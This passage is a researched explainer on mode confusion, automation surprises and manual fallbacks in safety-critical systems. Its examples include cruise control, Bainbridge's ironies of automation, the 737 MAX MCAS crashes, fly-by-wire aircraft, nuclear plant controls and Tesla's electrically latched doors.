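# Manual Fallbacks and Mode Confusion in Automated and AI-Assisted Safety-Critical Systems

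## Automation, modes and manual fallbacks

Automation is the use of machines and computers to do work that people would otherwise do. In aircraft, ships, power stations and hospitals, and increasingly in cars, it handles the moment-to-moment control of equipment that can kill people when it goes wrong. It has seldom replaced people entirely. Aircraft still have pilots and control rooms still have operators, but they spend less time moving the controls and more time setting goals for a computer and checking that it meets them. Researchers in human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people interact with machines, have examined this change of role for decades.

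In supervisory control, automation operates the process while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. It repeatedly measures and corrects the process without waiting for the person, who works in a slower cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening where necessary and learning for next time.

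### Cruise control and its modes

Cruise control is a small-scale example of supervisory control. The driver judges that 40 mph suits the traffic and presses a button to set that speed. The system then works the throttle to hold it, while the driver watches the road and brakes if the car in front slows down. The system has more internal states than most drivers would guess, and one of them surprised Asaf Degani, a researcher who studies this kind of problem.

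*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident Degani had with cruise control. He was driving in slow traffic on a wet night and set the cruise control at 40 mph. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator to travel at 60. By the time he reached his exit about ten miles later, he had forgotten the cruise control was on, and the car had no indicator to remind him. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve and a busy junction. He lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast and slow. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the junction. It was late, and no other cars were there.

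The system had five states, and the effect of lifting off the accelerator depended on which one was active.

| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | What happens with no foot on the pedals |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car slows |
| On, but not engaged | Driver | The car slows |
| On, with a speed in memory after braking | Driver | The car slows unless the driver presses "resume" |
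| Engaged, with the driver overriding it by accelerating | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then the system holds it there |
| Active | Cruise control | The system holds the set speed |

Each row is a mode, a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Degani acted as if the car were in one of the first two rows, but it was in the fourth. The switches are in the same position in the second and fourth rows, so nothing in the car could have shown him which of the two modes it was in. As Andre and Degani point out, even complete knowledge of the design would not have helped a driver who had forgotten the last setting. The system made only one change by itself, from the fourth row to the fifth. Such a change, which the operator did not command at that moment, is called an indirect mode transition.

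One incident, reported by the driver himself, does not show how often this happens on the road. But the analysis does not depend on frequency, because anyone who compares the five states with the dashboard can see that the information is missing.

### Two definitions of a mode

Text editors also have modes, and two well-known definitions of the term come from software designers. Larry Tesler's *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* repeats one that he first published in 1981. It defines a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for some time, belongs to no particular object, and has no role except to "place an interpretation on operator input". In an editor with separate modes for text and commands, the D key may type a letter or begin a deletion, depending on the mode.

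Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user's attention in his definition of a mode. DePaul University's course notes, *Modes*, quote him as calling an interface modal for a given gesture if its response depends on its current state and that state is "not the user's locus of attention".

The two definitions classify the cruise control in Degani's car differently. By Raskin's, it was modal for Degani on the ramp but would not have been for a driver who had the set speed in mind. Tesler's does not depend on what the driver is thinking, but it covers only how a system interprets input, and an active cruise control also works the throttle when the driver is doing nothing. Neither man was writing about machines that act on their own. For automation, it makes sense to keep Tesler's idea of a mode as a state of the machine, drop his restriction to input, and use a separate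 term for the user's attention. Under this definition, a mode can be harmless. Tesler, who spent years removing modes from software, accepted them in drawing programs, provided that the program showed the current tool where the user was almost certain to be looking.

### Confusion, surprise and failure

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do. An automation surprise is an action by the automation, or a failure to act, that its operator did not expect. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, connects the two through the operator's mental model, the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict its behavior. A surprise occurs when the system departs from the prediction, and mode confusion is a common source of surprises because the operator is using the wrong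 part of the model to predict.

Mode confusion can last a long time before it causes a surprise. Degani's began somewhere in those ten miles and did no harm until the ramp. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found the same sequence among airline crews. Pilots generally discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, rather than from the displays. By then there might be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter judged surprises most likely where automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, where the operator's mental model has gaps, and where feedback is weak. Degani's case met the first and third conditions but not the second, since he knew how cruise control works.

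These failures can happen when every part works, as in Degani's car. When Woods and Sarter raised such cases with designers, a common reply was that the system had "performed as designed", which was true but explained little. Calling the event human error also explains little. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats it as a breakdown of the whole human-machine system, because it takes both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Endsley (2019), in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her testimony to the US House of Representatives, cites an experiment that recreated the conditions of one automation-related accident. In it, 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew, so the cause is unlikely to lie mainly with the individual.

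Component failure and surprise can occur together, as they did in the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that Endsley was testifying about. In each crash, a single sensor supplied false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software that the pilots had never heard of responded to those readings as its designers had intended, repeatedly moving the aircraft's trim, and the crews could not work out what the aircraft was doing. A second sensor would have dealt with the false readings, but pilots still would not have known that the software existed.

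### Manual fallbacks and the option of stopping

A manual fallback is a way for a person to carry out a function when the automation that normally does it has failed or is wrong. For cruise control, the fallback is the pedals. The definition covers both cases because people often need to overrule automation that is running normally. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button because the door, though working properly, is closing at the wrong moment.

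A fallback matters more when a system cannot safely stop. If a train's automation fails, the train can usually brake to a halt, and a person is needed mainly to get it moving again or help the passengers off. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a person or another system must keep flying it.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) based advice for designers on this difference. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Manual shutdown is adequate if the process can safely run without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, an operator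 may "buy time" with responses drilled until they are second nature, which takes frequent practice in a realistic simulator.

Many systems do not fit neatly into either category. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in an extreme emergency a nuclear plant's electronics trigger control rod insertion and coolant injection, but the operators must then take follow-up action. Cars are also hard to classify, since a stationary car is safe in a car park but in serious danger in the fast lane of a motorway.

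### Level 2 and Level 3 driving automation

In cars, too, designers can define the person's role in the fallback very differently. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver "must constantly supervise", according to SAE's summary chart (2022). The driver must also be ready to take control with or without a warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains with the example of a system for motorway traffic jams.

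At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the system performs the whole driving task under limited conditions. The driver, called the "fallback-ready user" in the standard, may look away but must resume control after the automation issues a takeover request. The 2021 revision also allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, so the driver need not be the only protection.

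Several carmakers are now moving towards Level 3. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, aiming for deliveries in 2027. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) describes trials at motorway speed. A car at that speed covers 33 metres every second, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs seconds just to understand the road.

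### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper, a five-page essay mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, raised an earlier form of the question of whether a person can do what Level 3 requires. It begins with the designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to remove that person from the system. Bainbridge observed that designers also make errors, and that the operator is still needed for "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, these leftover tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

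Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. This also makes diagnosis harder, because when the plant responds strangely, the operator cannot tell whether the cause is the fault or a clumsy correction.

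Manual takeover also requires knowledge of the process, which people acquire by acting on it and seeing the result, and recall more easily the more often they use it. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the experience of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this.

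Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time.

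Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than in ordinary operation. But automation has removed the easy work that would have maintained that skill. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Short periods of manual control in each shift would help, as would simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

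This argument rests on psychology and plant studies, without accident rates, and is not a case against automation. Bainbridge reported an experiment in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. The argument applies most strongly to very reliable systems, because operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent. Endsley restated it in that form 36 years later, arguing that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. Endsley cited a list of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. The list shows that the problem is real and persistent, but it cannot show that automation made flying more dangerous, because nobody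 has a matching list of the accidents automation prevented.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism of automation to the training and procedures that organisations use to try to control human variability. According to the paper, few of these measures would work at all without people who adapt when the plan does not fit the situation.

A person's ability to operate a system and their knowledge of its state can fail separately. Degani had working pedals and knew how to drive, but he was wrong about what his car would do. A crew may also know exactly what has failed but have no working control with which to respond. In any system that relies on a human supervisor, that person must therefore still be able to operate the system and must know what state it is in.

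## How much protection a fallback adds

A manual fallback protects people only if it works when the automation fails. Reliability engineers can estimate how much protection it adds with a short formula, illustrated below with invented round numbers. The same terms apply to real systems. One term is the chance that the operators respond correctly, which on the Boeing 737 MAX was much lower than the manufacturer had assumed.

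### From failures to hazards

Suppose that a system's automation fails 0.0001 times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. A failure here includes wrong behaviour with no broken part. Without a fallback, each failure becomes a hazard: the process is out of control and nobody can correct it. With a fallback, the rate of hazards is

hazard rate = automation failure rate × [β + (1 − β) × probability that the fallback fails]

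β is the share of automation failures that also disable the fallback, which engineers call common-cause failures. If one computer runs a car's automatic wipers and the touchscreen with the manual wiper control, the driver loses both when that computer crashes. A power failure doesn't disable a mechanical door release, because the release needs no power. The example sets β at 0.05, so one automation failure in 20 leaves the operator with neither the automation nor the fallback.

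In the other 95% of cases the event does not disable the fallback, but its equipment may already have failed. Standby equipment can fail unnoticed because nobody is using it. If it fails 0.00001 times per hour and technicians test it every 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure between two tests is about 1%. The failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The equipment is therefore out of service about 0.5% of the time (0.00001 × 1,000 ÷ 2 = 0.005). This holds only if the test catches every fault and repairs follow at once.

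Even if the fallback equipment works, a person must notice the failure, understand it and act in time. The example assumes a 10% chance that the person fails to do so, which is the hardest number to obtain. Researchers have measured how long drivers need to take over from an automated car, for instance, but calculating a probability of failure from those times also requires specifying how many seconds the emergency allows.

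The fallback works if the equipment works and the person acts, which has a probability of 0.995 × 0.9, or 0.8955, so it fails about 10.5% of the time. The hazard rate is then 0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1045), or about 0.000015 per hour. This is 15 hazards per million hours, compared with 100 without a fallback. An engineer who considered only the two pieces of equipment would multiply 0.0001 by 0.005 and get 0.5 per million hours, which is too low by a factor of 30.

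### Which change helps most

Halving each of the inputs in turn shows where effort pays.

| Change to the example | Hazards per million hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | |
| Halve the automation's failure rate | 7.5 | 50% |
| Halve the chance that the person fails, to 5% | 10.2 | 32% |
| Halve β, to 0.025 | 12.7 | 15% |
| Test the equipment every 500 hours | 14.7 | 1% |

Better automation helps most, because its failure rate multiplies everything else. But the table holds the other inputs fixed, and if Bainbridge was right, operators lose skill as automation improves. If halving the automation's failure rate raised the operator's chance of failing from 10% to about 26%, the gain would disappear.

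In this example, making the operator more reliable is the most useful change to the fallback itself, but only up to a point. Even with a perfect operator and perfect equipment, five hazards per million hours would remain, all from common causes. When the operator fails 1% of the time, common causes account for more than three-quarters of the remaining hazards, and separating the fallback from the automation becomes more worthwhile than improving the operator further.

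Testing more often makes little difference here because the equipment is already tested regularly. If it were never tested over 50,000 hours (nearly six years of continuous running), it would be dead 21% of the time on average, and the hazard rate would more than double, to 33 per million hours.

### Interventions that do harm

People also step in when nothing is wrong, or when a fault would have passed harmlessly. A complete estimate needs another term for this:

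added hazard rate = rate of unnecessary interventions × chance that one causes a hazard

A fallback does more harm than good when this added rate exceeds the rate of hazards it prevents, which in the example is 85 per million hours. If operators intervene needlessly once every 100 hours, they do so 10,000 times in a million hours. The fallback then adds as many hazards as it prevents if about one in 118 of these interventions causes a hazard. At one in 1,000, it adds 10 hazards per million hours and is still well worth having, but at one in 100 it adds 100, and the system would be safer without it.

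The case for removing manual controls gets stronger as automation improves. Suppose the automation fails once in a million hours, while operators still intervene needlessly once in 100 hours and cause a hazard one time in 1,000 when they do. The fallback then prevents less than one hazard per million hours and adds 10, so removing the controls would cut the total from about 10 to one. This argument applies even to careful operators, because they have many opportunities to make a mistake and very few to help. Manual controls can also jam or be knocked by accident, and training people to use them costs money that could go into better automation.

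The argument depends on knowing that the automation is that good. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without a failure, under conditions that match its real use. A large fleet can accumulate those hours, but a new design starts without them, and its software may change before they add up. The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad, although a crash is worse than a needless stop.

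Designers can often keep most of the benefit by offering a more limited control. Passengers in a lift can hold the doors open or call for help, but they cannot control its speed. This works because a lift can stop and wait. An aircraft in flight cannot, so removing its controls makes every automation failure without an automatic remedy a hazard.

### What MCAS did

In the two 737 MAX crashes, the design relied on a good response from the pilots and did not get it. The software involved was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described its purpose in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and these tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal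 surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Pilots routinely trim an aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS automatically trimmed nose-down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle between wing and air passed a threshold. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure that angle. A pilot could stop or reverse the trimming with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

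The crew could also disconnect the electric trim motor with a pair of cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but disabled the pilots' own trim switches. After that, they could still turn a trim wheel by hand.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing removed a protection that worked without pilots having to diagnose the fault. On other 737s, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down trim. Boeing blocked that interruption while MCAS was active because MCAS had to be able to trim against a pilot who was pulling. Pulling back, the most natural reaction to a falling nose, therefore did not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down.

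### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the problem continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB noted that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions, and that Boeing used them across all its models.

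On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were for the equipment, procedures and training. The estimate of the crew therefore affected more than one term of the formula, because confidence in the pilots also justified accepting less reliable automation.

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The test reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the broken sensor that might cause it. The pilots felt the column grow heavy, saw the trim wheel turning and had few distractions.

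On the accident flights, the false sensor reading set off much more than MCAS. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, a loss of lift that usually means flying too slowly. The left-hand airspeed and altitude readings were wrong, and the NTSB found that the displays warned that they disagreed with the right-hand ones. The Ethiopian crew also had a caution light for the sensor's heating, then spoken warnings that the aircraft was sinking. Later in that flight, an overspeed alarm sounded while the column was still shaking to warn of a stall.

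Boeing's test measured a different probability from the one Boeing needed. It showed how pilots responded to runaway trim alone, but the crews had to identify runaway trim among several apparent emergencies, each with its own checklist.

### Three crews

The NTSB compared three flights with the same failure. On the first, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia countered several nose-down movements before the captain noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

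The aircraft's next flight was Lion Air 610, on 29 October 2018, with a different crew. The pilots repeatedly reversed the trim and at one point extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and they never used the stabilizer trim cutout switches, which would have stopped MCAS from moving the trim. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

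Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. By then the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. When the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) of force but used his trim switches for only two seconds. After a second MCAS movement he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled that movement but left most of the first in place.

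The first officer then suggested using the cutout switches. The crew used them about 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, based on the times in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report. A third MCAS command had no effect. The crew had used the right switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and only the hand wheel could now correct it.

### Why the trim wheel would not turn

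The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried the trim wheel for about five seconds and reported that it was not working. The wheel was intact, but air pressing on the tail resists any movement of the stabiliser. This resistance grows with speed, and also when the pilots pull hard on the column to hold up the nose of an out-of-trim aircraft. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft was close to the ground.

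Investigators used a Boeing test rig to measure the effect. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) gives the results and Boeing's calculation for the accident flight.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | One hand was enough |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky, with visible strain |
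| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 lb | Impossible with one hand, possible with two |
| Flight 302: about 340 knots, 2.5 units out of trim | 42 to 53 lb (calculated) | The first officer could not turn it |

The rig could not reproduce an aircraft more than 1.5 units out of trim, so nobody tested the accident condition on it. Each unit takes about 15 turns, so the first officer would have needed about 40 turns against the accident load. A technician who tested the wheel on the ground would have found nothing wrong. This is a weakness of the half-interval rule for standby equipment, because a test is useful only if it resembles the emergency.

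The false sensor reading also helped make the wheel so heavy by letting the aircraft fly too fast. The computer that sets engine power used the altitude from the left side, which was too low, so it did not detect that the aircraft had reached the height for reducing thrust. When the left and right airspeeds differed too much, the computer stopped sending valid thrust targets. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the speed kept rising. FlightGlobal reports a speed of 360 to 375 knots for part of this period, above the aircraft's limit of 340.

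One sensor fault had therefore activated MCAS, confused the crew and, through the excess speed, made the fallback wheel harder to use. A realistic β has to include such indirect routes. An engineer listing shared components might have missed this one and called the wheel independent, because it needed neither electricity nor software.

The crew flew for two and a half minutes with the motor cut out, pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. Then someone switched the motor's power back on. According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian investigators thought the pilots were probably looking for another way to relieve the force, while the NTSB found no evidence of the reason. The recorder shows only two brief nose-up trim inputs. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down for the fourth time, and the aircraft hit the ground within about half a minute, killing everyone on board.

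### Could the crew have recovered?

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause and suggested that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but not that it was the only one. In comments quoted by FlightGlobal, it said the crew could have kept control by reducing thrust manually and using the electric trim properly. The checklists for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed would have led them to disconnect the automatic throttle early. The NTSB also faulted them for restoring the cutout switches, contrary to the procedure.

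France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took a similar view. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, it accepted the findings on MCAS but concentrated on the period before MCAS first activated. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot despite the stall warning, and the pilots barely discussed what was happening. The first officer had about 300 hours of flying experience and seemed overwhelmed. The BEA also reported that crews in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to trim for as long as the column felt heavy. This is useful evidence that the technique works, but weaker evidence about an unprepared crew, because people taking part in an investigation of MCAS know what they are there to examine.

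The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report blamed production defects, while both foreign agencies thought a bird had struck it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The cause matters for Boeing's liability but much less for the design, because bird strikes and defects are both foreseeable and a system that depends on one sensor is vulnerable to both.

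The aircraft was much easier to recover before the crew used the cutout switches than afterwards. Until then, the electric trim worked and could have removed all the nose-down trim, so the NTSB has the stronger case on this point. In a simulator session described in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's interim report, a pilot tried and failed to return to the airport with the trim motor cut out and the stabiliser where the crew had left it, adjusting the thrust by hand.

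Slowing down at that stage would have made the trim wheel slightly easier to turn, but the pilots would have had to turn it further, because a slower aircraft needs more nose-up trim. At 300 knots the pilots in the simulator could not move the wheel, and a full correction would have taken 42 turns. At 220 knots they could barely move it, and a full correction would have taken more than 64 turns.

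So a crew could probably have saved the aircraft by doing the right things in the right order during the first minute or so. But a safety assessment using the formula needs the share of ordinary crews who would do so, with the training they had and all the alarms sounding. Two failures in preparing crews made a correct response less likely. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian investigators' list of contributing factors, which includes Boeing's failure to cover MCAS in its conversion course or provide simulator training for it. The BEA criticised the airline for sending out the new instructions only through an electronic document system, without checking that pilots had understood them.

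### Putting a number on the crew

The FAA had estimated this probability before the second crash. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency concluded 99 out of 100 crews could follow the new directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. The agency still projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software, because even a small chance of human error produces many accidents when enough aircraft fly for long enough.

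The crew of flight 302 needed nearly four times as long as the FAA allowed, and using the correct switches did not restore control. One crew cannot disprove a figure of 99%, but their case shows what it left out. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed chance of human failure. In the worked example, lowering that chance from 10% to 1%, with no change to the machine, cuts the estimate from 15 hazards per million hours to about six.

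A US National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk method, though the agency declined to discuss its MAX analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

The weakness was an old one. The NTSB cited a joint study by the FAA and industry which had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably did exist, but certification did not require them. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

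- Have Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed.
- Require the same of manufacturers of all other airliners certified in the United States.
- Notify foreign regulators of that wider requirement and encourage them to consider it.
- Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
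- Write those methods into the certification rules and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
- Develop design standards for systems that help pilots to identify a failure and decide what to do first.
- Require such systems on airliners.

Under the NTSB's recommendations, realistic tests would give engineers a more accurate estimate of how likely a crew is to respond correctly, and clearer alerts would make a correct response more likely. Engineers would still need to make the automation itself less likely to fail. When the NTSB reported, Boeing was already developing revised software that added further layers of protection to MCAS.

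## Fallbacks that work when power or software fails

The 737's trim wheel worked without electricity or software, but the pilot had to be strong enough to turn it. How much any fallback helps in an emergency depends on what it shares with the automation that has just failed and on what it demands of the person using it.

Designers mostly choose among four kinds of fallback. A mechanical linkage carries a person's movement to the equipment through rods, cables or gears. A hard-wired circuit connects a switch to a motor or valve with no software in between. A reversionary mode is a simpler mode, with fewer automatic protections, that a system enters after a failure or on command. In a manual procedure, people do the work themselves, often with paper and telephones.

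| Fallback | Example | Can work without | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical linkage | A lever and cable that open a car door | Electricity and software | Undamaged parts, and a person who can find and move the control |
| Hard-wired circuit | A switch that starts a reactor's safety pumps | The safety computers | Electricity, and working pumps and valves |
| Reversionary mode | An airliner's computers passing on the pilot's commands with fewer protections | Some sensors and some software functions | Usually the same computers, and a pilot who notices the change |
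| Manual procedure | Nurses keeping patient charts on paper | The normal computer system | Enough staff, practice, printed information and physical access |

### Fly-by-wire aircraft

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each surface on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has several layers of fallback.

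Airbus calls the usual flight-control mode normal law. A pull on the sidestick commands a certain manoeuvre, and the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply. After some failures the aircraft drops to alternate law, which removes part of this protection. Air France 447, an Airbus A330, had dropped to alternate law before it stalled over the Atlantic in 2009. Direct law is the next level down, where the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick and the pilots trim by hand. These reversionary modes need less data than normal law, so they are useful when the computers lack reliable data, but they cannot help if the computers themselves stop.

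Airbus spread the A320's flight control work over seven computers of several types, with different hardware and software, so that one design fault should not disable them all. If they did all stop, the pilots would still have mechanical connections from the trim wheel to the stabiliser and from the pedals to the rudder. Airbus meant these to keep the aircraft steady while the crew restarted the computers. They work only with hydraulic pressure, because the wheel and pedals operate valves and hydraulic power moves the surfaces. An A320 pilot therefore avoids the heavy loads that the crew of Ethiopian 302 faced, but depends on hydraulic pressure, which the 737's trim wheel does not need.

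An A320 on a training flight at Tallinn in February 2018 came close to testing this arrangement. A combination of faults stopped the sidesticks from controlling the elevators, the surfaces that normally raise and lower the nose. The instructor used the trim wheel and engine thrust to control pitch and return to the airport. The aircraft landed short of the runway and was damaged beyond repair, but all seven people on board survived.

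The Boeing 777 has a direct mode in which simpler electronics pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces, bypassing the primary flight computers. The pilots can select this mode with a switch if they distrust the computers. Mechanical cables also run to the stabiliser and to a pair of spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, in case of a total electrical failure. On the later A380, Airbus used a separate electrical connection instead of a mechanical one, with its own control unit and power source. An electrical fallback can therefore be independent if it does not share the computers or power supply that failed.

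### Manual controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators require that kind of separation. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy for plants that use computers to trigger their safety systems. These plants have several identical computers so that one can fail without harm, but the same software error could disable all of them, which is called a common-cause failure. Adding more identical computers would not prevent it.

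The policy required displays and controls in the main control room for starting the critical safety functions by hand. This equipment had to be independent of the safety computers and different in design. The commission's staff guidance put the connection downstream of the computers, so that manual commands would reach the pumps and valves without passing through software that might have failed. An industry standard, IEEE 603, requires manual controls to rely on as little equipment as possible and to need few operator actions. In 2023 the commission gave applicants more flexibility to justify other designs through risk analysis.

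Separate wiring protects against bad software but not against a loss of power. Losing power hardly matters for shutting down the reactor, because many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, and the rods fall into the core when the power fails. Cooling is harder because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and many plants need electric pumps to remove it.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, a tsunami flooded generators, switchgear and batteries, and operators lost most of their instruments as well as their controls. They wired up car batteries to get readings. At Unit 1 they sent teams into the dark reactor building to open vent valves by hand, but the accident had made one valve almost impossible to reach, and the team sent to open it had to turn back because of the radiation.

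### How an electric car door loses power

People may also be unable to use a fallback because they don't know where it is, and electrically latched car doors have made this a common problem. A conventional door handle pulls a rod or cable that releases the latch. In an electrically latched door, the handle or button is a switch that signals a controller, which powers a small motor in the latch.

The power normally comes from the car's low-voltage supply, usually a 12-volt battery, not directly from the large battery that drives the wheels. A car with plenty of charge for driving can therefore have doors that do not respond if the 12-volt battery runs down or a crash damages it or its wiring.

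In September 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from the 2021 model year. NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), describes nine complaints from owners whose doors would not open from outside. Most often, a parent had got out to fetch a child from the back seat, or had just put one there before a drive, and could not get back in. Four owners reported breaking a window.

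The latches appeared to be getting too little voltage. Repair invoices showed that owners later had the low-voltage battery replaced, but none of the complaints mentioned a low-battery warning beforehand. Power could be restored from outside by applying 12 volts from another source to two separate points on the car, but NHTSA doubted that owners knew this or had the means to do it.

The investigation focused on opening the doors from outside because that was the only case with no manual method. The car had mechanical releases inside, but NHTSA pointed out that a small child might be unable to reach or work them. Fallbacks that rely on the occupant are therefore little use when the only occupant is strapped into a child seat.

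By late October, the number of reports had risen from nine to 16. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025) required Tesla to supply its analysis of how people would get into a car without power, including its plan for removing trapped occupants. The agency also requested the conditions that triggered a low-voltage warning, data on earlier and later cars, and any studies of how people used the doors. If Tesla had done no such studies, it had to say so explicitly. Investigators raised similar questions about Boeing's assumptions on the 737 MAX.

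### Where Tesla put the manual releases

To open a front door of a 2022 Model 3 mechanically, the occupant pulls up a lever on the door, just ahead of the window switches. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary of a second case, the lever shown in the owner's manual has no label, and the car's rear doors have no mechanical release.

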